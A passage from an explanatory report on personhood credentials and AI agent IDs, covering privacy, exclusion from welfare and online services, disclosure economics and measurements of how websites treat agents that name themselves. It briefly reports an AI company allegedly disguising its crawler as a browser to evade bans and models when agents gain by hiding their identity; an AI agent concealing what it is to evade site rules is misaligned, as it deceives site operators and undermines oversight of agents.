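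This advantage of personhood credentials exists only where a site requires them, which Exa and Browserbase, for example, don't.

A site could close the gap by requiring people to show a personhood credential and agents to show an ID, and turning away visitors with neither. To pass as a human, an agent would then need a person's credential, which its operator could rent or buy. MJ Rathbun's operator could have used their own instead of paying for one.

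## What each scheme reveals about its users

A site that required one of the two credentials would learn something about every visitor it admitted. How much it learned would depend on which credential the visitor showed and on who else kept records. The forum would see an alias for Ana that no other service has, while the hotel might see an identifier for Tripbot that many other businesses have also seen.

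### What a personhood credential reveals

Suppose Ana enrols with her passport and her phone generates her secret, *s*, as in the simple scheme described earlier.

| Who is looking | At enrolment | When Ana uses the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Her passport details and the fact that she has enrolled | Nothing, not even that she used the credential |
| Forum | Nothing | Which issuer she used, her tag, and everything she does on the forum |
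| Issuer and forum together | What the issuer knows | What the forum knows, but the credential doesn't let them match her tag to her passport |
| Government with a court order | Whatever the issuer has kept | Whatever the forum has kept, including any email or internet address |

The protection against an issuer and a forum pooling their records matters most when the issuer is a government. Adler and colleagues point out that a government may be able to compel a service to hand over its records, which would give the government both sets. Ana's tag would still protect her, because neither set contains *s*.

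Her phone does contain *s*, and anyone who extracted it could calculate her tag for the forum and find every post she had made there, even years earlier. They could do the same for any other service. Secure hardware can make *s* harder to extract, but someone holding the unlocked phone might only need to open the forum to see her posts.

The forum also learns which issuer Ana used. If the issuer has 18 million users, this reveals little. If it is a town council that has enrolled 400 people, the forum learns roughly where she lives, and an investigator has only 400 people to consider. Local issuers make it harder for one person to collect several credentials, but they make each holder easier to find.

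Within the forum, a stable alias can reveal more about a user than open sign-up does. Under open sign-up, Ana could ask about an illness from one account and complain about her employer from another. With one account per credential, all these posts would appear under the same name. Allowing three unlinked accounts per credential would restore some of her privacy, but it would also let a manipulator pose as three people.

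### What the cryptography doesn't protect

Zero-knowledge proofs protect users' privacy when they use a credential, but not when they apply for it. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) compares what private issuers collect. Humanity Protocol takes a palm print with the user's phone, then records the veins in the palm with an infrared camera. It processes the data on the device but doesn't explicitly delete it. BrightID collects no biometrics and instead analyses an anonymised map of who knows whom. Proof of Humanity asks applicants to upload a photograph and a public video of themselves so that an existing member can vouch for them.

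Users mostly have to trust an issuer's promise to delete what it collects. Several countries, including Thailand, Kenya and the Philippines, have disputed World's claims about deletion or barred its rollout. If an issuer kept the data and it leaked, the harm would be hard to undo because, as DiResta notes, people can't change their fingerprints.

The credential also doesn't stop sites from tracking Ana through her browser. Adler and colleagues expect tracking to become somewhat harder where credentials replace email addresses and phone numbers, which people reuse across sites. But they warn that if credentials are inconvenient, companies may steer users towards something easier and less private.

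A dishonest service could use the credential as a pretext for collecting more personal information. In one attack that Adler and colleagues describe, the service tells users that they must upload a picture of their government ID to re-authenticate. A genuine service never needs this picture. But the request would sound plausible to people who know that credentials expire and that issuers repeat their checks, especially if honest issuers often ask for proof.

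Other users may also create pressure to reveal more. If abuse continued among people with credentials, proof of being human would no longer earn much trust, and people might feel obliged to add their name, job or photograph. A site that bans people from handing their accounts to agents would also have to keep monitoring them after they had proved they were human. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating app that looks for accounts active at all hours. Such a check might also flag a person with insomnia.

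### What an agent ID reveals

An issuer of personhood credentials can have no further role after enrolment, but an agent's deployer takes part in everything the agent does. Suppose the travel company gives each Tripbot session an ID of the kind Chan and colleagues propose.

| Who is looking | When Ana sets up Tripbot | When Tripbot acts |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Her account and perhaps her payment details | Her instructions and Tripbot's actions |
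| Hotel or other service | Nothing | The ID, any linked information it is allowed to see, and Tripbot's requests |
| Deployer and service together | What the deployer knows | Which account was behind each request |
| Government with a court order | The deployer's account records | The same connection, and any logs that either company has kept |

This can work even if the ID doesn't contain Ana's name, because a deployer may keep an internal database linking each ID to a user account, as Chan and colleagues explain. Attackers could steal the database, and an overreaching government could force the deployer to reveal who uses a particular system. A hotel with a genuine complaint would rely on the same database to find the customer responsible. A personhood credential protects Ana from being identified this way, but it doesn't help the hotel find that customer.

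Services can also learn a lot about users without the deployer's help. Chan and colleagues compare an agent ID to a cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser and reads on later visits. An advertising company with code on many websites can use its cookie to follow a browser from one site to another. A long-lived agent ID would allow similar tracking.

Suppose Ana keeps reopening the same Tripbot session, whose ID is "tripbot-2:8c41". On Monday it looks up clinics near the hotel, and on Tuesday it compares debt advisers. Neither site learns her name. On Wednesday it books the room and gives the hotel her name. If the three businesses compare their records, they can attach her name to all three visits.

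Cookies are in some ways easier to control than an agent ID. A browser normally sends a cookie only to the company that set it, and Ana can delete it. Tripbot would show the same ID to every service. Ana could start a new session for each task, but Tripbot would then lose its memory of earlier tasks, and services would lose Tripbot's record of past incidents.

The travel company could instead show each service a different alias and keep a private list of which aliases belong together. The clinic and the hotel could no longer match their records by ID, but the company could still trace complaints from both to the same session. But the list would become more valuable to a thief, and other details could still identify Ana. If Tripbot showed only the travel company's signature, services would learn less about her, but they couldn't tell her apart from a customer who had misbehaved.

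Incident records also risk identifying users, because they have to describe what happened. A colleague who knew about Ana's trip might recognize her from a report that a Tripbot session sent faulty requests to a small hotel in Lisbon at 11:10 one night. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and details of activity could identify users in this way. They also expect pressure to attach more information to IDs over time. If certain patterns of activity were found to be associated with abuse, services would want data on those patterns and might refuse some innocent users who fit them.

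A record of an agent's behaviour is also useful to people who want to influence its user. Chan and colleagues suggest that advertisers could try to get a particular instance to recommend their products, and that political actors could try to use that instance to sway its user's vote.

Linking a personhood credential to an agent doesn't necessarily make the agent private. In World's AgentKit, for example, a service looks up the wallet that signed the agent's message. If Ana's agent used the same wallet at a search engine and a remote browser service, both would see its address. They wouldn't learn her name from it, but they could connect her searches to her browsing.

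### Showing only some of the information

Selective disclosure lets a credential holder or an agent's deployer reveal one fact and withhold the rest. For example, Tripbot's deployer could confirm to the hotel that nobody had inserted instructions to bypass Tripbot's safety rules, without revealing the private instructions it had checked.

This limits what the service receives, but not necessarily what the issuer stores. ID.me, an American company that verifies people's legal identity, shares only the details that a website requests, but according to Larkin and DiResta, it keeps users' ID scans and biometrics in a central database. If a website requested only Ana's date of birth, ID.me would share only that, but it would still have a scan of her passport and her facial biometrics.

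Selective disclosure also can't control what happens to a fact after someone receives it. Chan and colleagues note that anyone who obtains a user's identity may pass it on, deliberately or by accident. Several harmless facts can also identify a person in combination, even if each proof is private by itself. If a forum knows that an anonymous member is over 65, lives in a town of 10,000 people and is a retired vet, only two or three people may fit.

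Estonia's national digital ID instead lets citizens see who has looked at their data, when and for what purpose, through an online tool that Larkin and DiResta describe. The tool doesn't prevent an official from looking, but it gives the citizen evidence for a complaint. A similar log for Ana's agent could show her when the travel company had connected an ID to her account, if the company recorded its own searches honestly.

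### Finding hidden agents means watching people

Agent IDs reveal nothing about people who don't use agents, which seems to be an advantage over personhood credentials, but these people still lose some privacy when websites try to catch agents that omit their IDs. The fingerprinting methods described earlier compare typing, mouse movements and browser details, so a site has to collect these from everyone before it can decide who is human.

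Chan and colleagues suggest using tests like CAPTCHAs to encourage agents to show their IDs. A visitor who failed would have to present an ID or accept restrictions. People would have to take the tests too, and many modern CAPTCHAs work by observing behaviour such as how a visitor moves the mouse.

A site that required a personhood credential wouldn't need to fingerprint visitors, as long as it didn't mind verified people using agents. If it kept fingerprinting them anyway, it would collect information that could link Ana's separate tags. Her privacy would then depend on the site not using that information to link them, as well as on the cryptography.

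### What people accept

Ide and Sharma (2025), in a paper also called *Personhood Credentials*, studied what potential users think of such credentials. They reviewed existing verification systems, then interviewed 23 people online in October 2024. Ten participants lived in the United States, twelve in the EU or UK and one in New Zealand. In 90-minute sessions, participants watched a video explaining personhood credentials and discussed their possible use in banking, healthcare, social media, AI chatbots, government services and employment checks. They then sketched designs that would address their concerns and, at the end, completed a short survey about which issuers and kinds of evidence they preferred.

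Governments were the most trusted issuers overall, followed by nonprofit organisations, but some participants considered private companies acceptable for social media and chatbots. One participant didn't want a government credential for social media because it would add "another layer of surveillance". Participants also disagreed about biometrics. One was comfortable with fingerprints but not with face scans, because street cameras could track people by their faces. Another thought iris scans were the most secure option.

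Some of their doubts were well founded. A participant who had heard of World guessed that it must keep some data from the iris scan to recognise her later. She preferred email because "I know what they are keeping". World does keep data derived from the scan, split among several organisations, to stop people from enrolling twice. Other participants wanted protections that could conflict. Several proposed repeated or random biometric checks to prevent sharing, while another wanted a temporary pass that stored no sensitive details.

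The study is more useful for showing why people object than for estimating how many do. It had 23 participants, 65% of whom had a background in technology, and they were reacting to a video and imagined situations. Later slides from the same project, Ide and Sharma's *Verifying Humanness*, list 27 participants and report a similar preference for private companies with oversight on social media.

DiResta found the same divide in a November 2025 survey conducted with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown. Over 75% of respondents were willing to use a credential for finance or medicine, against about 25% for social media. DiResta gave these figures before the survey's release, without the sample size or question wording, so they are best treated as rough.

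Anonymous personhood credentials add little at banks and hospitals, which usually need to know a customer's name. They would be most useful on social media and in public debate, where a site may need to count people without identifying them, but the fewest respondents wanted them there.

People don't always act on such preferences. The review *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) found broad public support for online age restrictions but much more ambivalence about the methods for enforcing them. It cautions that surveys may not distinguish what people think of a technology from whether they will use it. In a survey by the verification company SheerID (reported by Rijo, 2026, in *SheerID*), 43% of shoppers said they would give up a discount that required a national ID. Only 12% said too many steps would put them off, while 38% quit when a company asked for more information than they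 expected.

Food assistance is harder to give up than a discount. Digital Government Hub's *Digital Doorways to Public Benefits* draws on 2025 conversations with 33 people in three American states who had recently applied online for programmes such as Medicaid, food assistance and unemployment insurance. Participants regularly put aside privacy concerns to get benefits, and were split on whether they felt comfortable with biometrics. High use of a compulsory credential would therefore be poor evidence that people approved of it. None of these results concerns agent IDs, which a user might carry without noticing.

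### Free expression and the alternative of full identity checks

The strongest objections to personhood credentials apply even if the cryptography works. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that people may speak less freely if they merely fear that someone could connect their posts to their identity. Ana can't inspect the issuer's computers or check a zero-knowledge proof by hand. If she has just shown her passport to get a credential, she may reasonably hesitate to use it when criticising her government.

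People who refuse a credential could also lose credibility. Readers might dismiss their posts as the work of bots, or platforms might label them as disinformation. A hostile government could withhold credentials from its opponents to make their genuine complaints look fake. Even without such interference, someone banned from a forum for an unpopular opinion couldn't simply open another account.

DiResta, who helped write the original proposal, worries that credentials could turn the internet into a series of checkpoints. She points to the US Social Security number, which the government introduced in 1936 to keep records for Social Security payments. The paper card stated that it was not for identification. The tax authority adopted the number in 1962, a 1970 law required banks to collect it, and private companies began using it because nearly everyone had one.

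A personhood credential wouldn't create the same kind of file on each person, because its tags differ between services. But it could still end up being required almost everywhere. Issuers would then have considerable power over who could take part in public life as a recognised person, and DiResta notes that private issuers have a commercial reason to want as many services as possible to require the credentials.

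Adler and colleagues reply that the likely alternative is worse, because institutions overwhelmed by AI-driven deception may demand legal identity and end up with a record of what each named person does online. Identity checks are spreading. ID.me claims more than 157 million users, and Larkin and DiResta report that some regions now legally require platforms to check users' ages. But ID.me's growth doesn't show that an ordinary discussion forum would otherwise demand legal identity, because its customers include government agencies and shops that have to establish who qualifies for a benefit or discount.

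The privacy argument for personhood credentials is strongest for a forum that is about to require passport scans to keep out bots. A credential would let it limit accounts while learning much less about its members. The argument is weaker for a bank that must know its customers' names, since the credential couldn't replace the identity check, and for a site with an age limit, which needs proof of age rather than uniqueness. For a newspaper that currently lets anyone comment, a credential would add a check where there is none now.

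Credentials might encourage more checks by making them easier. Few websites would ask every visitor to scan a passport, but many might ask for a proof that takes one tap. Once people had the necessary app, a site could also ask for their age or nationality, which World's app can already confirm.

Adler and colleagues suggest two ways to limit this. Policymakers could decide where services should accept a personhood credential in place of a more intrusive identity check. Services could also use credentials for optional features and leave basic access open, so that people could refuse to get a credential, although that freedom would mean less if other users ignored everyone without one. DiResta would also keep much of the internet open to people who prove nothing, accepting some bots there so that people can speak without first asking an issuer to recognise them.

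## Who cannot get or use a credential

Some people who want a personhood credential may be unable to pass any issuer's check, or to use the credential afterwards. A rule that agents must carry an ID excludes software instead, which usually matters less. If the hotel refuses Ana's agent, Tripbot, she can book the room herself. But refusing an agent can also exclude a person who depends on it.

### People without papers, phones or scanners

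Adler and colleagues cited estimates that 850 million people had no official identification and that 3.3 billion had no digital identity for online transactions. Those numbers have since fallen to about 800 million and over 2.8 billion, according to *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone*, a World Bank presentation (Eichholtzer, 2026). The people without a digital identity include 1.8 billion adults. More than half of the people without any official ID are children whose births were never registered, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. In Sub-Saharan Africa, about one adult in five has no ID, and in Niger the gap between men and women reaches 20 percentage points.

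These figures don't show how many people would be unable to get a personhood credential. An iris scan requires no document, and a passport with a chip may be enough in a country that has no online ID system. But many people who could have a digital ID don't. In surveyed countries with online ID systems, the World Bank found that 32% of adults said they owned one and 23% had used it.

Lacking an ID can also make it harder to have a phone that could hold a credential, since about 41% of adults without an ID say they can't buy a SIM card. Eichholtzer warns that a digital wallet that runs only on expensive phones excludes the poorest people, and suggests printed QR codes or wallets stored on a remote server instead.

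Using a printed code or a remote server instead of a phone could reduce the privacy of a personhood credential. Ana's phone calculates a different tag for each service, but a printed code is the same wherever she shows it, so services could use it to link her accounts. A remote server could calculate separate tags for her, but if its operator held her secret, the operator could also find everything she had done with the credential.

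Refugees may have lost their papers or be afraid to ask the government they fled for new ones. Biometric Update's *Research calls for document portability to tackle legal ID crisis facing migrants* reports that Patrick Eba of the UN refugee agency wants national ID systems to include refugees and stateless people. This would give them a document that a credential issuer could check, but only if the host government agreed to include them.

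A biometric issuer could accept people without papers if they could reach a scanner. World's strongest proof requires a visit to an Orb, and some governments have stopped the scanning. DiResta points out that some people have no eyes or hands to scan, that manual work can wear down fingerprints, and that face recognition may become less reliable as people age. Vouching requires neither papers nor a scanner, but she notes that it can exclude newcomers, dissidents and isolated people. A dissident's friends might know that she is real but be afraid to be linked to her.

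### What happened when India required biometric matches

India's Aadhaar system gives each person a number linked to their fingerprints, irises and photograph. It establishes who its holder is, so it isn't a personhood credential. But India has required Aadhaar checks for food and other benefits on a very large scale, so it offers the best evidence of what happens when a check fails. The Wire describes Bonjh Hembrom, an 88-year-old farmer in the state of Jharkhand, who tried a ration shop's fingerprint scanner several times without getting a match.

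*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) measured the effects of stricter biometric requirements in India's largest social protection programme. It used large-scale randomised and natural experiments, which compare people who face a new rule with similar people who don't. Corruption fell, which was one of the government's aims, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point during the reforms. The comparison makes this stronger evidence than a count of complaints, because people can miss a ration for many other reasons.

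Failure rates varied by place and method. *Aadhaar Authentication Failure in the Public Distribution System of Andhra Pradesh* found that fingerprint checks failed for 94,030 of the 3.77 million ration cards tried in the first half of December 2017, or 2.5%. In one district, the rate was 5.2%. *Aadhaar enabled Public Distribution System in Delhi* found failure rates of 0.5% for fingerprints, 2% for iris scans and 18% for one-time passwords, which are codes sent to a phone. A technical backup can therefore be less reliable than the check it replaces. These rates don't show how many people went without food, since some people who failed one check may have succeeded with another method.

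India has since extended face matching to a nutrition programme for young children, pregnant women and new mothers. Rizwan (2026) reports in *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* that face matching became compulsory in July 2025. By the end of that year, 27.9 million of the 47.3 million eligible people had received rations through the system. That is 59%, although the article says 52.7%. The other 19.4 million can't all have failed a face match, because some hadn't completed the earlier paperwork and some centres had no food to hand out.

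In one case from Rizwan's interviews, a 26-year-old mother no longer looked like the photograph taken when she was 18. She couldn't complete the separate password check either, because her husband had the phone linked to her Aadhaar number and was working in Delhi. The programme removed her from its list. People who refuse the check can also lose a benefit. The Pulitzer Center's *No Match* (2026) reports that pensioners in Rajasthan who don't provide facial data get no pension.

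A personhood credential could fail less often than the face recognition used in Indian welfare, because a holder might need a biometric match only once, at enrolment. *AI in Welfare Systems* (Tyagi, 2026) notes that the Indian system requires people to pass a face check every time they collect a benefit, even though they have already shown that they qualify. Issuers that repeat their checks to catch rented accounts would create a similar problem. If a monthly face check failed for 2.5% of World's 18 million verified users, 450,000 people would need another way to verify themselves.

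### Small developers, archives and self-run agents

Signing an agent's requests takes little effort, but the developer also has to publish a key and persuade websites to trust it. Being on Cloudflare's list of verified bots helps earn that trust. An earlier version of the list's rules, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy*, required more than 1,000 requests a day across several websites. A hobbyist's script that checked a library catalogue once a day would have made too few requests to qualify.

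The 2026 rules list no such minimum, but developers still have to apply. If Cloudflare rejects them, they have to ask its support staff why, because the dashboard doesn't give the reason. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* argues that new or niche agents start at a disadvantage if websites rely on one company's list.

Self-run agents aren't excluded in principle. Goose, one of the first four signed agents that Lee announced, runs on users' own computers. But Block, the payments company that built Goose, worked with Cloudflare on the launch, and somebody with a home-made agent couldn't easily do that.

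Well-known archives and research institutions are in a better position. Cloudflare has had categories for both, with the Internet Archive and the Library of Congress among its examples, though websites can still block their bots. A student collecting pages for a thesis doesn't have a well-known name to support an application. Some researchers also need to make some visits without identifying themselves, for example to check whether a website shows agents different pages from the ones it shows people.

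Device attestation would put small developers at a further disadvantage. Mozilla (2026), the maker of Firefox, criticises a proposal Google abandoned in 2023 that would have let websites check which browser and operating system a visitor was using. If sites had accepted only approved browsers, launching a new one would have been almost impossible. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) adds that requiring device attestation excludes people with older devices.

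A legal requirement could have wider effects than one company's list. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes requiring AI agents that take economically significant actions to register, and requiring businesses to check that they have. Unregistered agents might lose access to the legitimate financial system. People who buy things themselves would face no new identity checks under the proposal, but someone who shops through a home-made agent would have to register it or stop using it for shopping.

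### When refusing a tool excludes a person

Suppose Ben, who joined the forum earlier, is blind and uses a screen reader, a program that reads web pages aloud and lets him move around them with a keyboard. His local council's housing benefit form is badly designed and doesn't work with the screen reader, so he asks an AI agent to fill it in.

If the council bans agents, it blocks Ben's application. A humans-only rule could also block it, even if Ben proves he is human with a personhood credential, because the rule would still forbid the agent to complete the form. The council could avoid this by accepting agents that act for verified people, as long as Ben could get a credential.

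Ben may have trouble even without an agent. A bot detector that expects mouse movements might flag someone who never uses a mouse as a bot. Cloudflare gives screen-reader users as one example of how the human patterns that detectors look for are changing, but it doesn't say how often detectors misclassify them.

How much harm a refusal does depends largely on whether the user has another way to do the same thing in time:

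| What the website refuses | What the user could do instead | What somebody might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tripbot's request for a hotel room | Ana books it herself | A few minutes |
| A hobbyist's daily library script | Check the catalogue by hand | Some convenience |
| An archive's crawler | Ask for permission, perhaps after the page has changed | A public record |
| Ben's agent at the council | Phone or visit, if the council allows it | Housing benefit |

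Who loses out, and how badly, can change over time. The council's same ban on agents would be much more serious for Ben if the council closed its office and phone line. In the archive's case, the people who lose out may be readers who look for the page years later.

### How well the remedies work

Accepting several kinds of issuer helps people who can pass one check but not another. Suppose there are three issuers and each excludes 10% of people. If the exclusions are unrelated, one person in 1,000 will be unable to get a credential; if all three issuers exclude the same people, 10% will be unable to get one. The real figure is probably in between, but the World Bank finds that poorer, less educated and rural people are less likely to have or use an ID, and the same people may live far from a scanner. Each added issuer also weakens the service's limit on accounts per person.

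Staff can help people who fail every automatic check, but they need the authority to override a failed check. Tyagi recommends human oversight, offline alternatives and deadlines for resolving complaints. Rizwan describes Shyamla Devi, a worker at a nutrition centre who was told to remove at least four children after face matches with their mothers failed. She kept feeding them from the food she had. Elsewhere, a supervisor told workers that future supplies would depend on how many people had passed the face check, so a worker who made exceptions could run out of food. In February 2026 the programme began to accept other documents from pregnant women and new mothers, but a supervisor has to approve each one.

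Services can also require credentials only for extra features. A forum could let anyone read and make one post a day, but require a credential to post more. This works less well for things like voting or housing benefit, which can't be divided into basic access and extra features. People without a credential need another way to qualify for these.

For self-run agents, the most promising model is Let's Encrypt, whose website certificates are free and automatic. EFF's *Free TLS Certificates from Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (2025) describes Certbot, a program that fetches a certificate and sets up the web server to use it. Similar software could give every self-run agent a key and a certificate during installation. Chan and colleagues note that encrypted connections became normal without central enforcement, largely because browsers and search engines promoted them. They suggest limits on how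 fast agents without IDs can make payments, not a ban.

The comparison is imperfect because a browser only needs a certificate to check that it has reached the right website, while a hotel worried about abuse also cares how many agents one person controls. Free, unlimited certificates wouldn't show that. An issuer could limit certificates to one per personhood credential, but then people who couldn't get the credential couldn't get the certificate either.

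Cloudflare has proposed a common format for registers of agents' keys, which would be a simpler way to help lesser-known developers because anyone could publish a register. A university, for example, could list its students' research bots without waiting for Cloudflare to approve each one.

Mozilla describes a broader approach called Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it began to sketch with Cloudflare, the Chrome team and others in May 2026. Any organisation that issues scarce accounts could vouch for its users. Ben's email provider or VPN company, for instance, could give him a token, which his browser would exchange for a credential with a usage allowance. A website could raise or lower the allowance based on his behaviour, without learning who he was or which company had vouched for him. His agent could carry the same credential, so the council could give the agent as much access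 as it gave Ben.

PACT would limit how much people can do but wouldn't count them, since one person may have accounts with several companies. This makes it unsuitable for a vote but easier to join than a system that requires an iris scan or a passport. Websites couldn't tell which company had vouched for a user, so they would have to give every newcomer the same starting allowance. Mozilla expects them to set it low enough for the least reliable company they accept. People with no suitable account would have to use today's methods, such as creating an account or solving a CAPTCHA, and a picture puzzle would be especially hard for Ben.

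## Why anyone would carry a credential, and when they would hide

Few websites or laws require either kind of credential, so both schemes depend largely on people and operators wanting to take part. Adler and colleagues suggest that an incentive could arise on its own, because if trustworthy principals verify their agents, people may start to suspect unverified ones. The idea comes from economics, where it is called the unravelling result.

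### How silence becomes a bad sign

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains that sellers who can prove their quality for free will do so, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this result in 1981.

Suppose five AI agents are selling identical second-hand bicycles on TradeHub, the imaginary marketplace. A buyer who knew how reliable each agent's principal was would pay €50 to the most reliable, and €40, €30, €20 and €10 to the others. Buyers know these five values but not which agent is which. If nobody proves anything, they offer everyone the average, €30. Then:

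1. The €50 and €40 principals prove their reliability, because each can get more than €30.
2. Buyers now know that the silent agents are worth €30, €20 and €10, so they offer €20. The €30 principal therefore offers proof too.
3. Two silent agents remain, and buyers offer them €15. The €20 principal offers proof.
4. Only the least reliable agent is still silent, and buyers offer it €10.

If proof costs €6, the process stops sooner. The €20 principal would keep €14 after paying for proof but can get €15 by staying silent. Silence is still a bad sign, but it no longer identifies the worst seller.

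A personhood credential gives buyers less information than this, since it shows only that a real person is behind the agent. *Coarse Grades* shows that when certification is costly, a pass-or-fail certificate can lead more people to take part. Suppose TradeHub's certificate showed only that a principal was among the best four. Buyers would offer €35, the average of €50, €40, €30 and €20. The €20 principal would have €29 left after paying for the certificate, more than the €10 offered to the one uncertified agent. More principals would take part, but buyers couldn't tell the best from the fourth best.

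A credential can't be used to tell an honest person from a swindler if both can get one equally easily. An agent's credential would then be a sign of good behaviour only because its principal could lose the right to use it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives TRUSTe as an example of a certificate that was too easy to get. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

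### When the argument fails

Unravelling works only if proof is cheap, false claims are detectable, and disclosure brings a reward. Dranove and Jin list further assumptions, including that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller discloses nothing.

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested that assumption in a laboratory with 324 people. In each of 45 rounds, one player saw a number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it to another player, who then guessed it. The first player couldn't lie and earned more if the guess was high, while the second earned more if it was accurate. In theory, every first player who saw a 2 or higher should reveal it.

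About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 revealed their number, but most players with a 2 hid theirs. Hiding a 2 was more profitable because guessers tended to overestimate hidden numbers. Behaviour eventually matched the theory only in the version where players learned the hidden number after every round. A summary of how often other players had revealed each number was not enough.

Websites rarely get such clear feedback. A forum may never find out whether a silent account was a bot, so its members can rarely learn how suspicious of silence they should be. The experiment can't show how large this effect would be online, but it gives a reason to doubt that suspicion of silent accounts alone would push most people to get credentials.

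Agents on ordinary websites have a further reason not to identify themselves. Buyers on TradeHub know that all five sellers are agents, but a hotel doesn't know which visitors to its website are agents, and most visitors without an agent ID are people. An agent that hides therefore benefits from the good reputation of human customers. Whether it should identify itself depends on how websites treat agents that do.

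### How websites treat agents that give their name

Chen and colleagues measured this in October 2026. They started with the 10,000 most popular sites in Tranco, a public ranking, and could make valid comparisons on 4,705. Their program requested the same page several times within a minute or two, sometimes as Chrome and sometimes under another name. When it posed as an AI agent, it changed only the name in the User-Agent line. They used three Chrome requests to see how much the page changed by itself, and counted a refusal only if all three had succeeded.

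The program received the same page as Chrome on 74% of sites when it called itself ChatGPT-User. It received an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. Other names gave different results:

| Name the program gave | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| GPTBot, which collects training text | 26.2% | 4.3% |
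| Googlebot, Google's search crawler | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Refusals matter more than alterations here. Most alterations probably had little to do with AI, since sites also altered pages for the unknown bot. One exception was a major news publisher that showed a bank's sponsored text to every AI name but not to browsers or Googlebot. A refusal can also mislead the agent's user. When Chen and colleagues had six AI models answer questions using the refused versions of 38 pages, the answers nearly always differed in some important way from those based on the real pages.

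Most of the refusals came from a few companies' rules. Cloudflare and Akamai, a similar company, served 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Cloudflare refused ChatGPT-User 27% of the time and the unknown bot less than 1%. In 88% of cases where a site refused an agent fetching pages for a user, the site had not disallowed that agent in its robots.txt file.

The researchers' program used ChatGPT's name but ran on a university network, so sites that refused it were turning away an impostor. These results therefore may not show that websites punish honesty. To test the real software, Chen and colleagues had Anthropic's own Claude fetcher request 180 pages that sites had refused to give the researchers' program when it called itself Claude-User. The fetcher received 77% of them. It did not try to fetch another 14%, for example because of a site's robots.txt file,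 and sites blocked it on only 2%.

Proof of identity therefore seems to remove most of the penalty, but the two tests aren't directly comparable. The 21% figure is for ChatGPT's name on 4,705 sites, while the 77% figure is for Claude on 180 pages. Sites could recognise the Claude fetcher by its published network address, so the test doesn't show whether a signature would work as well. The fetcher also used different software from the researchers' program, which might have affected some results.

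The penalty also varied with where the request came from and which site received it. Sites refused ChatGPT-User 16% of the time when it used a home connection and 12% when it used an Australian data centre. Less popular sites refused agents that fetch pages for users only about 8% to 11% of the time.

### What honesty costs

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an agent gains by hiding. Suppose each successful visit to a website is worth *v* to the agent's operator, and sites refuse a share *r* of visits when the agent gives its name. Honesty then costs *r* × *v* per visit. If the agent hides, every visit succeeds, but there is a probability *p* that the site later catches it and imposes a penalty *F*. Hiding stops being worthwhile when the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

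*p* × *F* > *r* × *v*, or *F* > *r* × *v* / *p*

The table sets the value of a visit at €1. This value and the chances of getting caught are invented, so the results are only illustrative.

| Agent that identifies itself | Cost of honesty per visit | Penalty needed if sites catch half of hidden visits | Penalty needed if sites catch one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown name, no proof | €0.06 | €0.12 | €6 |
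| Well-known AI name, no proof | €0.21 | €0.42 | €21 |
| Well-known AI name on travel sites, no proof | €0.37 | €0.74 | €37 |
| Well-known AI name with proof | €0.05 | €0.10 | €5 |

The last row assumes that proof would recover 77% of the visits that ChatGPT-User lost, as it did for Claude. The travel figure comes from only 83 sites, but it suggests that an agent like Tripbot would have more reason to hide than one that reads software manuals.

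If a developer honestly gives a home-made agent a new name, rather than passing it off as ChatGPT, sites may treat it like the unknown bot and refuse it only about 6% of the time. That could change if the name became well known before the developer could prove the agent's identity.

Verification reduces the penalty needed to deter hiding because agents lose less by being honest about what they are. Better detection of hidden agents also reduces it, but even tools that performed well in tests may work less well against agents designed to evade them. If hidden agents are caught only one time in 100, a penalty equal to the value of one visit would be far too small to deter any agent in the table.

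Websites also have trouble imposing large penalties, because a banned operator can often return within minutes. Losing a place on Cloudflare's list or the use of a personhood credential would be a harsher penalty, but still harsher ones might have to come from courts or regulators.

Some operators already hide. Chen and colleagues cite an August 2025 report by Cloudflare, which alleged that the AI search company Perplexity switched to a generic browser name to get around sites' bans on its crawlers.

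### Making it worthwhile to identify an agent

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to encourage agents to carry IDs, such as having websites limit how quickly visitors without IDs can use a service. Suppose the hotel allowed 12 searches a minute without an ID and 120 with one. Ana would hardly notice the lower limit when she searched by hand, but an agent making 600 searches would need 50 minutes instead of five. The limit would barely affect an agent that needed only one booking, and an operator could avoid it by spreading the searches over ten network addresses.

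Letting agents skip CAPTCHAs if they show an ID would save them time only while CAPTCHAs are still hard for them to solve. Chan and colleagues described CAPTCHAs as a possible interim measure.

Governments could also require banks to ask for an ID when an AI system makes a large payment. Banks already have to check identities for certain transactions, and the sums would justify the extra effort. But an agent using Ana's online banking could still pretend to be Ana, and one that knew the threshold could split a large payment into smaller ones. The bank would have to add up payments from the same account and look for hidden agents.

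Even without a law, large companies could press others to issue agent IDs by refusing to deal with agents that have none. A travel company that wanted its agents to book rooms at a major hotel chain would then have to issue IDs. This gets around the problem Chan, Wei and colleagues identify in their 2025 paper, that an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Hotels don't want to build a system for checking IDs that agents don't carry, so agent developers have little reason to issue them.

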